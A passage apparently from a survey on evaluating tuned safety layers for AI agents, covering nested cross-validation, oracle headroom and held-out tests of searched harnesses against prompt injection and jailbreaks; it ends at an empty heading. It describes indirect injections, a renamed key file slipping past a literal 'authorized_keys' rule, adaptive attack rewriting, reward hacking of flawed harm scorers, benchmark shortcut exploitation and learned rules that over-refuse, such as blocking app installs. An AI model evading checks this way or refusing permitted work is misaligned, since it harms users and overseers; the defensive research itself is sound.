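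None of these four benchmarks offers a separate source of information, so Jiang and colleagues tested the prior-gated class on TextVQA, which asks about images containing text. The gate used the output of text-recognition software and had a loss of 0.8212, against 0.8445 for the best simpler controller. The instance-level controller did not receive the recognised text, and more examples would not have supplied it. Despite having 5,000 examples, that controller had a loss of 0.8595, worse than the 0.8463 of the best fixed action.

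### How far to trust the threshold

The formula can mislead when errors are rare, as harmful actions usually are, because it uses the AUC in place of the share of errors in the low-scoring group, and the two can be very different. If an agent proposes a harmful action 1% of the time, the lowest-scoring 30% of its actions contain at most 3.3% harmful ones, however good the score. With a break-even share of 20%, asking a person about all of them would be a net loss. Yet with an AUC of 0.9, the formula would give a margin of 0.7 and an *n_min* of five examples. The theorem assumes that the low-scoring group contains enough errors, which a developer has to check separately.

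The evidence for the theory is also weaker than the match in the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues computed *α* and *β* from the same held-out examples on which they scored the controllers, so the "predicted" winners are explanations after the fact. The theory also doesn't guarantee the router's win on FOLIO, because its separate sample-size bound for routers is above 400 examples on that dataset. The win fits the general idea that coarse choices need less data, but it is a single result on 203 questions.

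### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts, fits a candidate on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. If a developer does this for many candidates and reports the best score, that score has selection bias, even though each candidate was scored on data it had not been fitted to. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that a validation score can be overfitted in this way, and that the resulting bias can be as large as the real differences between learning algorithms. They therefore argued for treating the choice of settings as part of fitting the model and repeating it from scratch within every fold.

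*Nested* cross-validation does this with two loops:

1. Divide the tasks into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation of every candidate on the other four parts, and choose the one with the best average score.
3. Refit the chosen candidate on all four parts, and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

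The data set aside does not influence the choice it is used to evaluate. However, the average describes the whole tuning procedure rather than a particular governor, since different rounds may select different ones. Jiang and colleagues ran the procedure with five random seeds, for a total of 25 rounds per benchmark. On HallusionBench, the inner loop selected the instance-level class in 20 rounds. On A-OKVQA, it selected that class in 15 rounds and the router in 10, so the data barely distinguished between the two.

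They also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen class can be than the best one, but on a benchmark of FOLIO's size that limit is more than 80% of the largest possible loss. Gains there were around 0.03, so the limit offers no practical assurance.

Nested cross-validation doesn't remove the problem of near-duplicates, so the developer has to keep all rewordings of one attack in the same part.

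### Oracle headroom and the edX study

An *oracle* selector uses the outcomes to pick the best candidate for each input. Its score minus that of the best fixed choice is the *oracle headroom*, the most any selector could gain from those candidates.

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026) measured this headroom for five models that predict which students will drop out of an online edX course. The main setting used 800 student records to train selectors and 200 to test them, with five random seeds. The best single model was right 76.2% of the time and the oracle 82.5%, a gap of 6.3 points. Across 16 combinations of observation and prediction periods, the gap averaged 9.7 points.

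No learned selector recovered any of it. A classifier trained to imitate the oracle's choices scored 75.2%, and selectors trained by reinforcement learning scored between 74.3% and 75.3%. On a larger sample of 8,000 training and 2,000 test records, the imitation classifier matched the best single model at 75.3% but did not beat it.

The selectors had little to learn from in the data. For a typical record, only 39% of the ten most similar records had the same best model. Part of this mismatch is harmless, because in 78% of cases at least two models were right and the choice between them made no difference. But adding 13 more measures of how much the models disagreed did not raise accuracy.

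The comparison was slightly unfair to the selectors, because Crosse and colleagues chose the best single model using the test records. A developer would have to choose one using the training records. The imitation classifier beat a model chosen that way by 0.6 to 1.1 points. A selector may therefore be of some use even if it can't beat the best single model chosen in hindsight.

An oracle gap can also overstate how much a selector could gain. If one model is right 76% of the time and a second answers by coin flip, the oracle scores 88% because the coin flip is right on half of the first model's errors, but no selector could predict which flips would be right.

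### A robot-action selector on new data

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* measured how much of the headroom, the apparent gain from picking the best candidate action, is luck. The usual method in robotics restores a simulator to the same state, tries each candidate once and keeps the best outcome. With 16 candidates, this raised success from 46.1% to 58.3%. But the robot's later moves are partly random, so a candidate can succeed because of what happens afterwards. When the researchers ran each candidate several times, a selector that had seen three outcomes per candidate achieved only about 9% of the apparent headroom on a fresh run. On a second benchmark, they used 17 runs per candidate and estimated the usable share at between 24% and 66% for three robot models.

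*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between candidates in a similar experiment. In 82% of 263 states, all eight candidates led to the same outcome on every run, and a learned selector did 1.66 points worse than choosing at random.

Real headroom was larger when the candidates differed more, for example when they shifted the robot's planned movement by several centimetres. The best-of-N researchers' first selector for such candidates used none of this headroom. The average alternative was worse than the robot's own plan, so cross-validation chose the setting that always kept that plan. The researchers then added a gate that predicts whether the plan will fail, and let the selector choose an alternative only when the gate predicts failure.

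The researchers tuned this second selector on 320 states by comparing 1,000 configurations. The best one had a cross-validated gain of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of success per decision. Nested cross-validation put the gain of the whole tuning procedure at 0.025, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.041. On the test split, the frozen selector had a gain of 0.020, but the split had only 56 states and the interval was too wide to show that the selector helped. A preregistered test on 400 new states also gave a gain of 0.020, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.034.

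The gain therefore persisted, and it shrank surprisingly little for a choice among 1,000 configurations, probably because many of them differed only slightly. Whether the selector had trained on the same tasks mattered more, accounting for about half the gain in full episodes of a harder type. Success in those episodes rose from 62.6% to 76.0% when it had trained on the same tasks, but only to 69.8% when it had not.

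### A tool-selection gate whose gain held

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) reports a much larger gain from a selector that corrects a language model's choice of tool and has very little to tune. The selector takes the three tools that the model rates most likely and finds the one whose description receives the most attention inside the model. It replaces the model's choice with that tool only when the ratings of the top two tools are close. Without this restriction, the selector made one of four models worse on a separate set of confusable tools.

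The selector raised the share of correct tool choices from 78.0% to 89.9% on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, run with three models. It corrected 128 wrong choices but replaced 21 correct ones with wrong ones. Chen had set the threshold for "close" at each model's median, computed on the same tasks. When Chen instead chose the threshold on one part of the tasks and tested it on the rest, accuracy improved in every split, by an average of 12.1 points, compared with 11.9 originally.

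A tuned selector can clearly hold up on held-out data. In this case, tuning set only one number, and the selector helped at every fixed threshold tried between 0.5 and 3.0, so there was little room to overfit to particular tasks.

But a result on a held-out split of the same benchmark is weak evidence about other settings. On multi-step airline-booking tasks, the same selector made tool choice 27 points worse. Even on the original benchmark, the gain depended on making the model choose from a list of tool names. When Chen also checked the arguments passed to the tool, the whole procedure scored 19.1 points below letting the model write the call freely.

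### Mismatched splits and task families

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a selector that chooses, at each step, whether a tool-using agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. To get training data, they copied the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted option at each. They scored each outcome as task success minus penalties for interaction and for an unauthorised irreversible action.

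The decision points came from 82 families of related tasks. Liu and colleagues shuffled the families and assigned 60% to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, so that variants of one task never appeared in more than one set. They later withdrew a comparison between the selector and its baselines because the scoring program had reserved 25% of families for validation instead of the 20% used in training, so the scored families did not match those held out during training. This kind of error can cause training families to be counted as held-out without any warning.

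They replaced it with a corrected analysis over 120 random splits. The selector beat the best fixed action in 93 of them, by 0.0092 on average with a standard error of 0.0016. Of 18 selectors tested, only three beat the fixed action. Those that lost included asking a model to choose and several rules based on the model's confidence. As in the edX study, they chose the fixed action in hindsight on each test split.

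That standard error understates the uncertainty in the gain, because the 120 splits reshuffle the same 82 families and more splits add no new kinds of task. A *family-clustered* interval resamples whole families to estimate how the gain would vary with a different set of families. It ran from −0.0005 to 0.0374, which includes zero and is about six times as wide as the interval from the splits.

Liu and colleagues then ran the same selectors on 89 families not used in development. The gain was zero to four decimal places. The new tasks had less headroom than the earlier ones (0.0377 compared with 0.1107), but capturing the same share of it would still have produced a gain of 0.0031, about ten standard errors above the observed result. On the new families, the selectors identified the best option no better than chance.

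In full runs, Liu and colleagues added a stopping rule, which returns control to the agent once the selector has proposed the same option *k* times in a row. They had fixed *k* at three beforehand, and later compared other values:

| *k* | Gain on the 82 development families | Gain on the 89 new families |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0376 | 0.0355 |
| 3 | 0.0358 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.0353 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0119 | −0.0072 |

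The first three settings perform almost equally on the development families, so a developer could have chosen *k* = 4 without seeing any problem and lost nearly all the benefit on new tasks. In the main runs, the family-clustered intervals for *k* = 3 also included zero, both on the development families and on the new families for the two agents that have such intervals there.

The selector did not make the agent safer. On the development families with one agent, it raised the overall score but also raised the rate of critical errors by 2.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe the result as one about task competence, not safety.

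### Exploiting an imperfect harm scorer

The edX, robot-action and tool-selection studies cover selection but not safety, since they measure accuracy or task success. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* is a safety study, and it shows a failure that can occur without any tuning. A robot proposes up to 75 candidate actions at each step, a simulator predicts what each would do, and a scorer combines predicted safety with predicted progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects, then ran each of 60 tasks ten times and counted the real violations.

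Going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5% with a perfect scorer, but only to 9.1% with the flawed scorers. With more candidates, the flawed scorers also missed more of the unsafe actions they selected. Even the rule that first removes predicted violations chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75.

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's proposals are harmful actions that the scorer rates as safe, and that such actions tend to look best for the task because they cut corners. A selector that picks the highest-scoring candidate will then usually choose one if it is available. The chance that at least one is available is 2.5% with five candidates and 31% with 75.

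This failure and overfitting both favour options whose scores overstate how good they are, but the remedies differ. A governor overfitted to 100 tasks depends on chance features of those tasks, so testing it on new tasks reveals the error and tuning it on more tasks reduces it. A flawed scorer makes the same kind of mistake on every new task. A held-out test will reveal the resulting harm only if something other than that scorer judges the outcomes and the agent has as many candidates to choose from as it will in use.

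The researchers refitted the selector's weights on safety and progress to compensate for each type of error, with mixed results. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, they fitted the weights on three tasks, and violations on the other 57 fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. When it responded too weakly, the same procedure worsened both safety and task completion. For noise in object positions, they fitted the weights on all 60 evaluation tasks, which should have made the results look better than they would on new tasks, but violations still rose.

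## Experiments that search for a safety layer on one set of tasks and score it on another

The selectors in the previous section chose among options that a developer had defined. In an automated search, a language model writes the safety layer, reads what went wrong and tries again. The margin for a fixed list of candidates therefore doesn't apply, and the evidence has to come from tasks that the search never used.

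### The EvoSafeHarness search loop

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. It searches for a safety harness, made up of a written policy and a program, for an agent whose model stays fixed. The policy works only as far as the model follows it, but the program can inspect, rewrite or block a tool call regardless.

Each search covers one model in one domain, such as finance. It starts from a specification of the domain's tools, trust boundaries and security requirements, together with principles distilled from two existing defences. Four components then repeat a cycle:

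| Component | What it has access to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The specification, and all earlier harnesses with their scores and failures on the search tasks | Writes a new policy and program |
| Criticizer | The specification and the new harness, but no search tasks, scores or reasoning from the Designer | Looks for the cheapest way around each rule, and sends the harness back if renaming a file or rewording an instruction would defeat it |
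| Staged evaluation | The search tasks | Checks that the harness loads, then runs it on 3, 12 and finally 30 tasks |
| Analyzer | The harness, its scores and full records of its runs | Sorts the failures by cause and logs which changes helped |

The score is utility minus attack success rate, so a harness that refuses everything scores zero. The staged evaluation stops testing a harness after 12 tasks only if it is clearly more than 10 points worse than no defence. When the budget runs out, the search returns the harness with the highest score on all 30 tasks.

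The main test uses DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark with simulated file-system, finance and telecom tools. Each domain has 60 training tasks, divided equally among legitimate requests, direct attacks (the user asks for something harmful) and indirect attacks (the harmful instruction is hidden in content that the agent reads). The search takes its 30 tasks from this pool and uses them to write rules and to compare harnesses, so they serve as both the training and dev splits. Another 100 tasks per domain form the test split, which is in a separate directory that the search code can't reach.

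The searches were short. Across 22 archived searches, the staged evaluation tested 93 candidates, or about four per search.

### Results on the held-out tasks

Li and colleagues ran 15 searches, one for each combination of five models and three domains. The table gives the average results on the test tasks, in percent, alongside those of three defences designed by experts. Two of these defences, CaMeL and DRIFT, separate trusted instructions from untrusted data in different ways. The third, Progent, writes a minimal set of permissions for each request.

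| Defence | Utility | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 50.9 | 40.4 |
| CaMeL | 69.7 | 44.3 | 31.1 |
| DRIFT | 77.1 | 49.3 | 35.2 |
| Progent | 56.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

Selection bias cannot explain the large reduction in attack success, because none of these tasks influenced the choice of harness. Across the 15 combinations, the harnesses blocked 385 attacks that had succeeded without a defence and let through 11 that had failed without one. The comparison with the other defences is less even, because Li and colleagues adapted each of those once and used it unchanged everywhere, while EvoSafeHarness had training tasks for every model and domain. Some of its advantage may therefore come from tailoring that could also have helped other defences, such as Progent.

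Results for single combinations are much less certain than the averages. Each combination was tested on 30 legitimate tasks, 35 direct attacks and 35 indirect attacks, so one attack changes a rate by 2.9 percentage points. Where a harness stopped all 35 attacks of one type, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 8.2%, by the calculation in the section on mathematics. Utility intervals with and without the harness overlap in all 15 combinations. The averages draw on more runs, but the five models faced the same tasks, so the 12.6% is based on only 105 different direct attacks.

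The harness also performed worse than average in some cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the file-system domain, it reduced the success rate of direct attacks only from 94.3% to 74.3%. Scams aimed at a finance firm's clients succeeded in 9 of 15 runs both with and without the harness. In those cases, the user had asked the agent to email the client, and the harm was in what the message said.

A held-out split can also miss over-refusal if it lacks the legitimate requests that a rule would block. One finance harness stops the agent from combining an asset sale with a payment to an outside account, because the combination can drain a client's money. But people also sell assets to pay bills. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the split contains no such request, so blocking these requests doesn't lower the measured utility.

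### The same search without the Criticizer

Li and colleagues repeated the search for one model, Kimi-K2.5, with and without the Criticizer. In each domain they ran one search of each kind and tested the chosen harness on the same 100 held-out tasks. Scores are again utility minus attack success. The last two columns count rules that rely on literal names from the benchmark, such as the name of a particular file or tool.

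| Domain | Search score, with | Search score, without | Held-out score, with | Held-out score, without | Literal rules, with | Literal rules, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 0 | 1 |
| File system | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 2 | 4 |

On the search tasks, the harnesses made without the Criticizer scored higher than those made with it in two domains and tied in the third. On the held-out tasks, they scored lower in all three, by 19.5 points on average and by 31.0 in the file-system domain. A developer who saw only the search scores would have picked the harness that did worse on held-out tasks in two of the three domains.

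For example, suppose several search tasks try to trick the agent into adding an attacker's key to authorized_keys, a file that on many servers lists the keys that let people log in without a password. One harness refuses any command containing the text "authorized_keys". Another refuses any command that would give an outsider lasting access. Both block all of these attacks and get the same score, so running the same tasks again wouldn't distinguish them. But an attacker who points the login service to a key file with a different name gets past the first harness and not the second.

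The file-system harness made without the Criticizer had a rule of the first kind. It also relied on fixed lists of start-up files, file-transfer programs and messaging tools. During the search, the Designer found that one of these checks depended on file names, and wrote two later versions that checked the action's effect instead. The search still returned the brittle version because it broke ties in favour of the harness that used fewer resources. The Criticizer avoids this by sending a brittle rule back before it is scored.

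Rules that rely on literal names don't explain the whole loss, though. In finance, neither harness had such a rule, and both failed equally often when Li and colleagues renamed the targets of seven attacks, yet their held-out scores differ by 18.6 points. In telecom, the one literal rule checked for personal data only when the agent used two named tools. The held-out tasks come from the same simulated service and probably use those tools too, so the rule may explain little of the loss. The audit that counted the literal rules is also weak evidence. Its totals are small, at five and two, and the auditor, Sonnet 4.6, had also acted as the Criticizer, so it would tend to find fewer faults in harnesses it had already reviewed.

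The generalization gap is hard to interpret here as well. In the file-system domain, the harness made with the Criticizer scored 46 points higher on held-out tasks than on search tasks, and the other harness scored 5 points higher. Evidently, either the two sets differed in difficulty or the 30 search tasks gave a poor estimate. Comparing two harnesses on the same held-out tasks avoids this problem.

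The average difference of 19.5 points is unlikely to be due to luck with the test tasks, since its standard error is about 6.5 points if all the test runs are treated as independent. That standard error leaves out variation between searches, which may be large. In the main experiment, the same Designer model, working with an earlier version of the Criticizer, designed a file-system harness for the same model. That harness scored 51.4 on the same test split, about the same as the 50.5 *without* the Criticizer in the ablation. Several searches of each kind would be needed to tell how much of the difference the Criticizer causes.

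Even without the Criticizer, the search produced useful harnesses. Kimi-K2.5 averages about 16 points on this score across the three domains when unprotected. Harnesses made without the Criticizer raise that average to 59, and those made with it raise it to 79. Overfitting therefore reduced the gain on new tasks, but most of the gain remained.

### SHE and SafeEvolve

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) searched on far fewer tasks. It took the first 200 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of risky situations for agents, and used 15 for the search and 185 for the final evaluation. In each of 20 rounds, every search task ran twice in each of six versions, one without an attack and five with different attacks, for 180 runs per round. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the failures and edited the system prompt, the rules, a memory of difficult cases or the tool policy. The search kept an edit only if it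 improved safety on the 15 tasks without lowering utility.

Without a defence, 34.6% of attacks succeeded. Qu and colleagues' starting harness reduced this to 8.6% and the search reduced it further to 5.5%, so most of the protection came from the initial design. The search helped more with utility under attack, which was 38.7% without a defence, 33.5% with the starting harness and 47.6% after the search. Qu and colleagues' protocol sets the 185 tasks aside, but they label these results "held-in", probably because the tasks come from the benchmark used for tuning. They give no table of scores on the 15 search tasks, so the generalization gap is unknown.

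Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can miss over-refusal, as one of the learned rules illustrates. In one task used for the search, the agent is told to "download the best note-taking app on my phone", and the benchmark counts installing the app as unsafe. The search produced a rule that allows recommendations but blocks installation. Other tasks in the benchmark may follow the same convention, in which case the rule would also improve the score on held-out tasks, even though it would be over-refusal for a phone assistant's owner who wants the app installed.

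GPT-5.5 is another shared element, because it both wrote the edits and graded the Agent-SafetyBench runs. In a second, more independent test, Qu and colleagues ran the frozen harness on new tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The harm score was 51.9% without a defence and 19.8% with the starting harness. The search roughly halved the remaining harm, to 9.8%.

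*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept the public benchmarks out of its search. Language models wrote small simulated environments in Python, with fixed rules to check whether the agent completed the task and whether an attack succeeded. The search used these simulations to improve a safety prompt and a library of short written "skills", such as treating the contents of a web page as evidence rather than instructions. The skill-writing model's prompt forbids benchmark-specific names and answers, much as the Criticizer does.

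SafeEvolve also trains the agent's model, which is not part of a safety layer. Mao and colleagues report separate results with the model frozen, which are shown here. The figures are percentages, except for the AgentHarm scores, which run from 0 to 100. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test indirect attacks.

| Frozen model | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentHarm harm score | AgentHarm benign score |
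|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no skills | 2.4 | 59.8 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 56.5 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, final skills | 0.9 | 65.0 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, no skills | 13.4 | 44.3 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, final skills | 2.0 | 49.5 | 5.8 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 50.5 |

Safety improved on every benchmark for both models, but utility fell for one model on AgentDyn and for the other on AgentHarm. The evaluation is a harder test than a random split of one benchmark because both the tasks and the software that runs them are new.

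It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the search. The library already held 26 skills when the search began, and the search added 21 without changing the three most general ones. With only those three, Qwen3.5-4B had attack success rates of 0.7% on AgentDojo and 4.3% on AgentDyn, as good as with the full library. The more specific skills mattered mainly on AgentHarm, where they lowered the harm score from 30.6 to 16.8, and some of them were also in the library before the search. Mao and colleagues plot the reward on the simulated tasks, but that reward isn't comparable with the benchmarks' attack success rates, so these results don't provide a measure of the generalization gap either.

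In EvoSafeHarness, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the search. Li and colleagues also ran the search for Kimi-K2.5 without the principles taken from existing defences. The held-out score fell by about 10 points on average, to 68, compared with 16 for the unprotected agent.

### Searches for better task performance

Other researchers have used similar search loops to make agents more capable. Their experiments measure task success rather than safety, but they test more directly whether a harness written using one set of tasks helps on others.

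In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. The search edited the harness based on training results, and validation results determined which version was kept. On the test tasks, the success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

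Wang and colleagues conclude that the search overfits severely to its training tasks. Their other results suggest a further explanation, that the search found little that helped even on its own tasks and so had little benefit to carry over to new ones. When they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, the average success rate of a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The 34-task test is also too small to rule out a modest benefit, since each task is worth 2.9 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) divides its tasks better for this purpose, searching on 50 tasks from a coding benchmark and testing on the other 450.

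A search can also find something useful that helps less and less as the tasks change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, evaluated agents that carry out AI research and engineering, with scores from 0 to 1. They ran four rounds of harness search on three randomly chosen system-optimisation tasks, using the model LongCat-2.0, and then froze the result. The harness gained three simple habits: identify what the task's scoring program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. The gain over the original harness was:

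- +0.12 on the three tasks used in the search
- +0.06 on other system-optimisation tasks with the same model
- +0.03 on system-optimisation tasks with a different model, GPT-5.5
- no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

The gain halved on new tasks of the same kind and disappeared on other kinds. The third result reflects a change of model, so the list doesn't simply order results by how much the tasks differ. The list also comes from a single search. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that a search on more varied tasks would transfer better. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes that approach by drawing each training batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for all of them at once.

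Running a search for longer can lower the held-out score. *EMHO* (2026), which searches for harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects, reports several runs in which later versions kept or improved their search score while their held-out score levelled off or fell. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual remedy, choosing a version on separate validation tasks, is unreliable. Choosing this way raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other 6.

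Ding and colleagues also show how a held-out score can mislead. Many questions in one mathematics benchmark include an option stating that one of the other answers is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was right every time. Three different search methods produced harnesses that exploited this pattern. With one of these harnesses, a small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. The shortcut worked on held-out questions because the same people had written both splits in the same way.

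To measure such effects, Ding and colleagues removed each shortcut they could find from the final harness and reran the harness. In the 21 settings where the search had clearly raised the score on its own tasks, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain. Nobody has reported this analysis for EvoSafeHarness, SHE or SafeEvolve.

### Why a safety search might generalise differently

The safety searches kept large gains on held-out tasks, while the search on Terminal-Bench kept none. One likely reason is that the safety tasks left more room for improvement. Without a defence, about half of the direct attacks on DecodingTrust-Agent succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, agents with a basic harness already solved most tasks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may reflect the model's limits. With Sonnet 4.6, the safety harnesses also made no measurable difference in finance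 or telecom, where attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in only 2.9% and 1.4% of runs.

A harness can block a harmful payment without making the model more capable, whereas solving a harder programming task may require knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. One safety rule can also cover many attacks. In one finance test, a hidden instruction turned the user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness didn't detect the instruction, but it rejected the sale because the user had asked to buy. That check works however the attacker words the instruction. In several EvoSafeHarness searches, a general rule like this replaced a set of narrow ones, and the smaller harness also stopped attacks that used previously unseen routes.

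Safety benchmarks may make generalisation look easier than it is, because a harness can learn the attack template if the search and test attacks share one. EvoSafeHarness reached 0% attack success on held-out AgentDojo tasks, but both splits used the same family of attack wording. It also reached 0% on AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and workflows. SafeEvolve's simulated tasks differ more from the benchmarks, but they also include instructions planted in tool results, the basic form of attack in AgentDojo.

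The search method also matters. Li and colleagues gave a safety objective to Meta-Harness, a general method for improving harnesses, and ran it on Agent-SafetyBench with GLM-5.2. Measured by utility under attack minus attack success, its harness scored 47.3 on the held-out tasks, compared with 61.9 for EvoSafeHarness and 52.0 for the same agent with no defence. Li and colleagues attribute the drop below the undefended agent to broad refusals and to rules based on surface features of the attacks. They don't report Meta-Harness's score on the search tasks, so it is unclear whether its harness overfitted or did poorly on those tasks too. The comparison covers only one model and one search by each method.

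Attackers can study a frozen harness and change their approach, a difficulty that ordinary tasks don't pose. Li and colleagues tested this with a program that rewrote each attack based on the agent's response. The share of tasks on which an attack had succeeded rose from 10.7% with the original wording to 17.9% after eight attempts, and didn't rise further by the sixteenth. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test covered only 28 tasks and the increase came from two of them.

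## Two tuned safety layers followed through repeated revision

The searches in the previous section ended with one test on held-out tasks. Developers usually go on to read the failures, change the safety layer and test it again, and the data used in each round can no longer give an independent result. Two case reports record enough of this process to show which of their results still count as held-out.

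*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness developed at Intel for chat models whose weights the user can't change. Keyword rules score each prompt's risk and select safety guidance to go with the prompt. *Spotlighting* puts untrusted content, such as a customer's message, inside tags and tells the model to treat it as data. An output guard replaces risky replies with a refusal.

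### How Enmo Safety accepts a change

Each tuning round changes one thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers the prompts in the training split, which Khan and colleagues call the "evolve" split. GPT-5.3-Codex reads up to eight of the failures and proposes one update, such as a new keyword pattern or a new sentence in the safety prompt. A program rejects proposals that are too long or that plainly weaken safety. It then runs the old and new versions on the dev split and keeps the new one only if it meets three conditions:

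- It gives no more unsafe replies than the old version.
- It refuses benign prompts at most two percentage points more often.
- It improves on at least one of these two measures.

The tuning loop never reads the test split. The prompts come from six public benchmarks and cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, agent tasks, injected instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each benchmark contributed 20 items to the evolve split, 20 to dev and 25 to test.

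Over seven rounds, GPT-5.3-Codex made eleven distinct proposals. The program rejected five before scoring them and four after the dev comparison. It accepted the other two, both sentences meant to reduce over-refusal, but they passed very narrowly on a dev split of 90 attack items and 30 benign ones. The first sentence reduced benign refusals from ten to eight, and the second reduced unsafe replies from one to none. The program had initially rejected the first sentence because a platform error lost one item, and one unsafe reply in 89 counted as worse than one in 90.

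The second sentence begins "For benchmark tool-use tasks" and tells the model to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox. That is true in the benchmark but may be false in a real office. GPT-5.3-Codex had only benchmark failures to work from. The dev and test items came from the same benchmarks, so the sentence passed the dev check, and testing wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Khan and colleagues conclude that a person should review each change before release.

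### The first test

On Haiku, the harness reduced the injection success rate from 8.0% to zero but raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.0% to 2.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex had proposed the changes but was not itself tested with them during tuning. With the harness, its injection success rate fell from 24.0% to 16.0%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%.

Khan and colleagues trace the harm to the harness's wording. The prompt told the model not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms, and the list omitted misinformation. Haiku then wrote persuasive false political posts that it refused to write without the harness. No misinformation item had failed on the evolve split, so the tuning loop gave no sign of the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex already refused no benign requests, so instructions against over-refusal could only make it less safe.

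None of these differences was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the items the harness fixed and the items it broke, then gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness fixed 4 items and broke 10, which gives *p* = 0.18.

That test pools all 150 items, so fewer injections offset some of the extra harmful replies. On the 75 harmful requests alone, harmful replies rose from 1 to 8 with the harness. Only one of these items had failed without the harness, so the harness either broke seven and fixed none (*p* = 0.016) or broke eight and fixed one (*p* = 0.039). Choosing this subset after seeing the results weakens the evidence, but the rise is unlikely to be just noise, because the same version again did worse than no harness on both models when Khan and colleagues later ran it on new items.

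### New items after a redesign

Khan and colleagues responded by listing every harm category in the prompt and including the sentence against over-refusal only when the keyword rules found nothing suspicious. They also changed the acceptance rule to require that an update fix at least two dev items in total and not increase unsafe replies on either model.

They had used failures on the first 150 test items to decide what to change, which made those items dev data, so they took the next 25 items from each benchmark for the second test. *PACE*, by ZayxShawn (2026), a study of how self-improving agents accept changes, points out that a fresh holdout for every round keeps the results valid but requires a steady supply of labelled data. Enmo Safety used 890 test items over four rounds, and by the third round one benchmark had only eight unused goals left.

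Developers who can't get new test items can at least label the result correctly. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which describes a harness that controls what agents may execute, reports a comparison that passed on its fifth run, after changes that affected the evaluation. The paper classifies that result as development evidence, not as a confirmatory test.

The new Enmo Safety items were only partly new, because the jailbreak items wrap each harmful goal in one of five standard templates. Three of these templates appeared in the evolve and dev splits, and two were initially held out. One of the held-out templates, a fictional framing, accounted for some of Haiku's failures in the first test. Once the developers had read those failures, that template was no longer held out, even when it contained a new goal. Every later test used the same five templates, so none measures how the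 harness handles an unfamiliar one.

The table shows the percentage of attack items that led to an unsafe reply. The first round of tuning produced version 8, and the second produced version 12.

| Test | Items | Version | Haiku 4.5, no harness | Haiku 4.5, harness | GPT-5.3-Codex, no harness | GPT-5.3-Codex, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Second | 150 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
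| Holdout, new judge | 290 | 12 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

In the second test, the redesign removed the extra harm on Haiku but not on GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the dev check now included GPT-5.3-Codex and its failures there had halved from eight to four. Spotlighting alone reached 0.0% on Haiku and 2.7% on GPT-5.3-Codex, so the rest of the harness seemed to add nothing.

### A corrected judge and an untouched holdout

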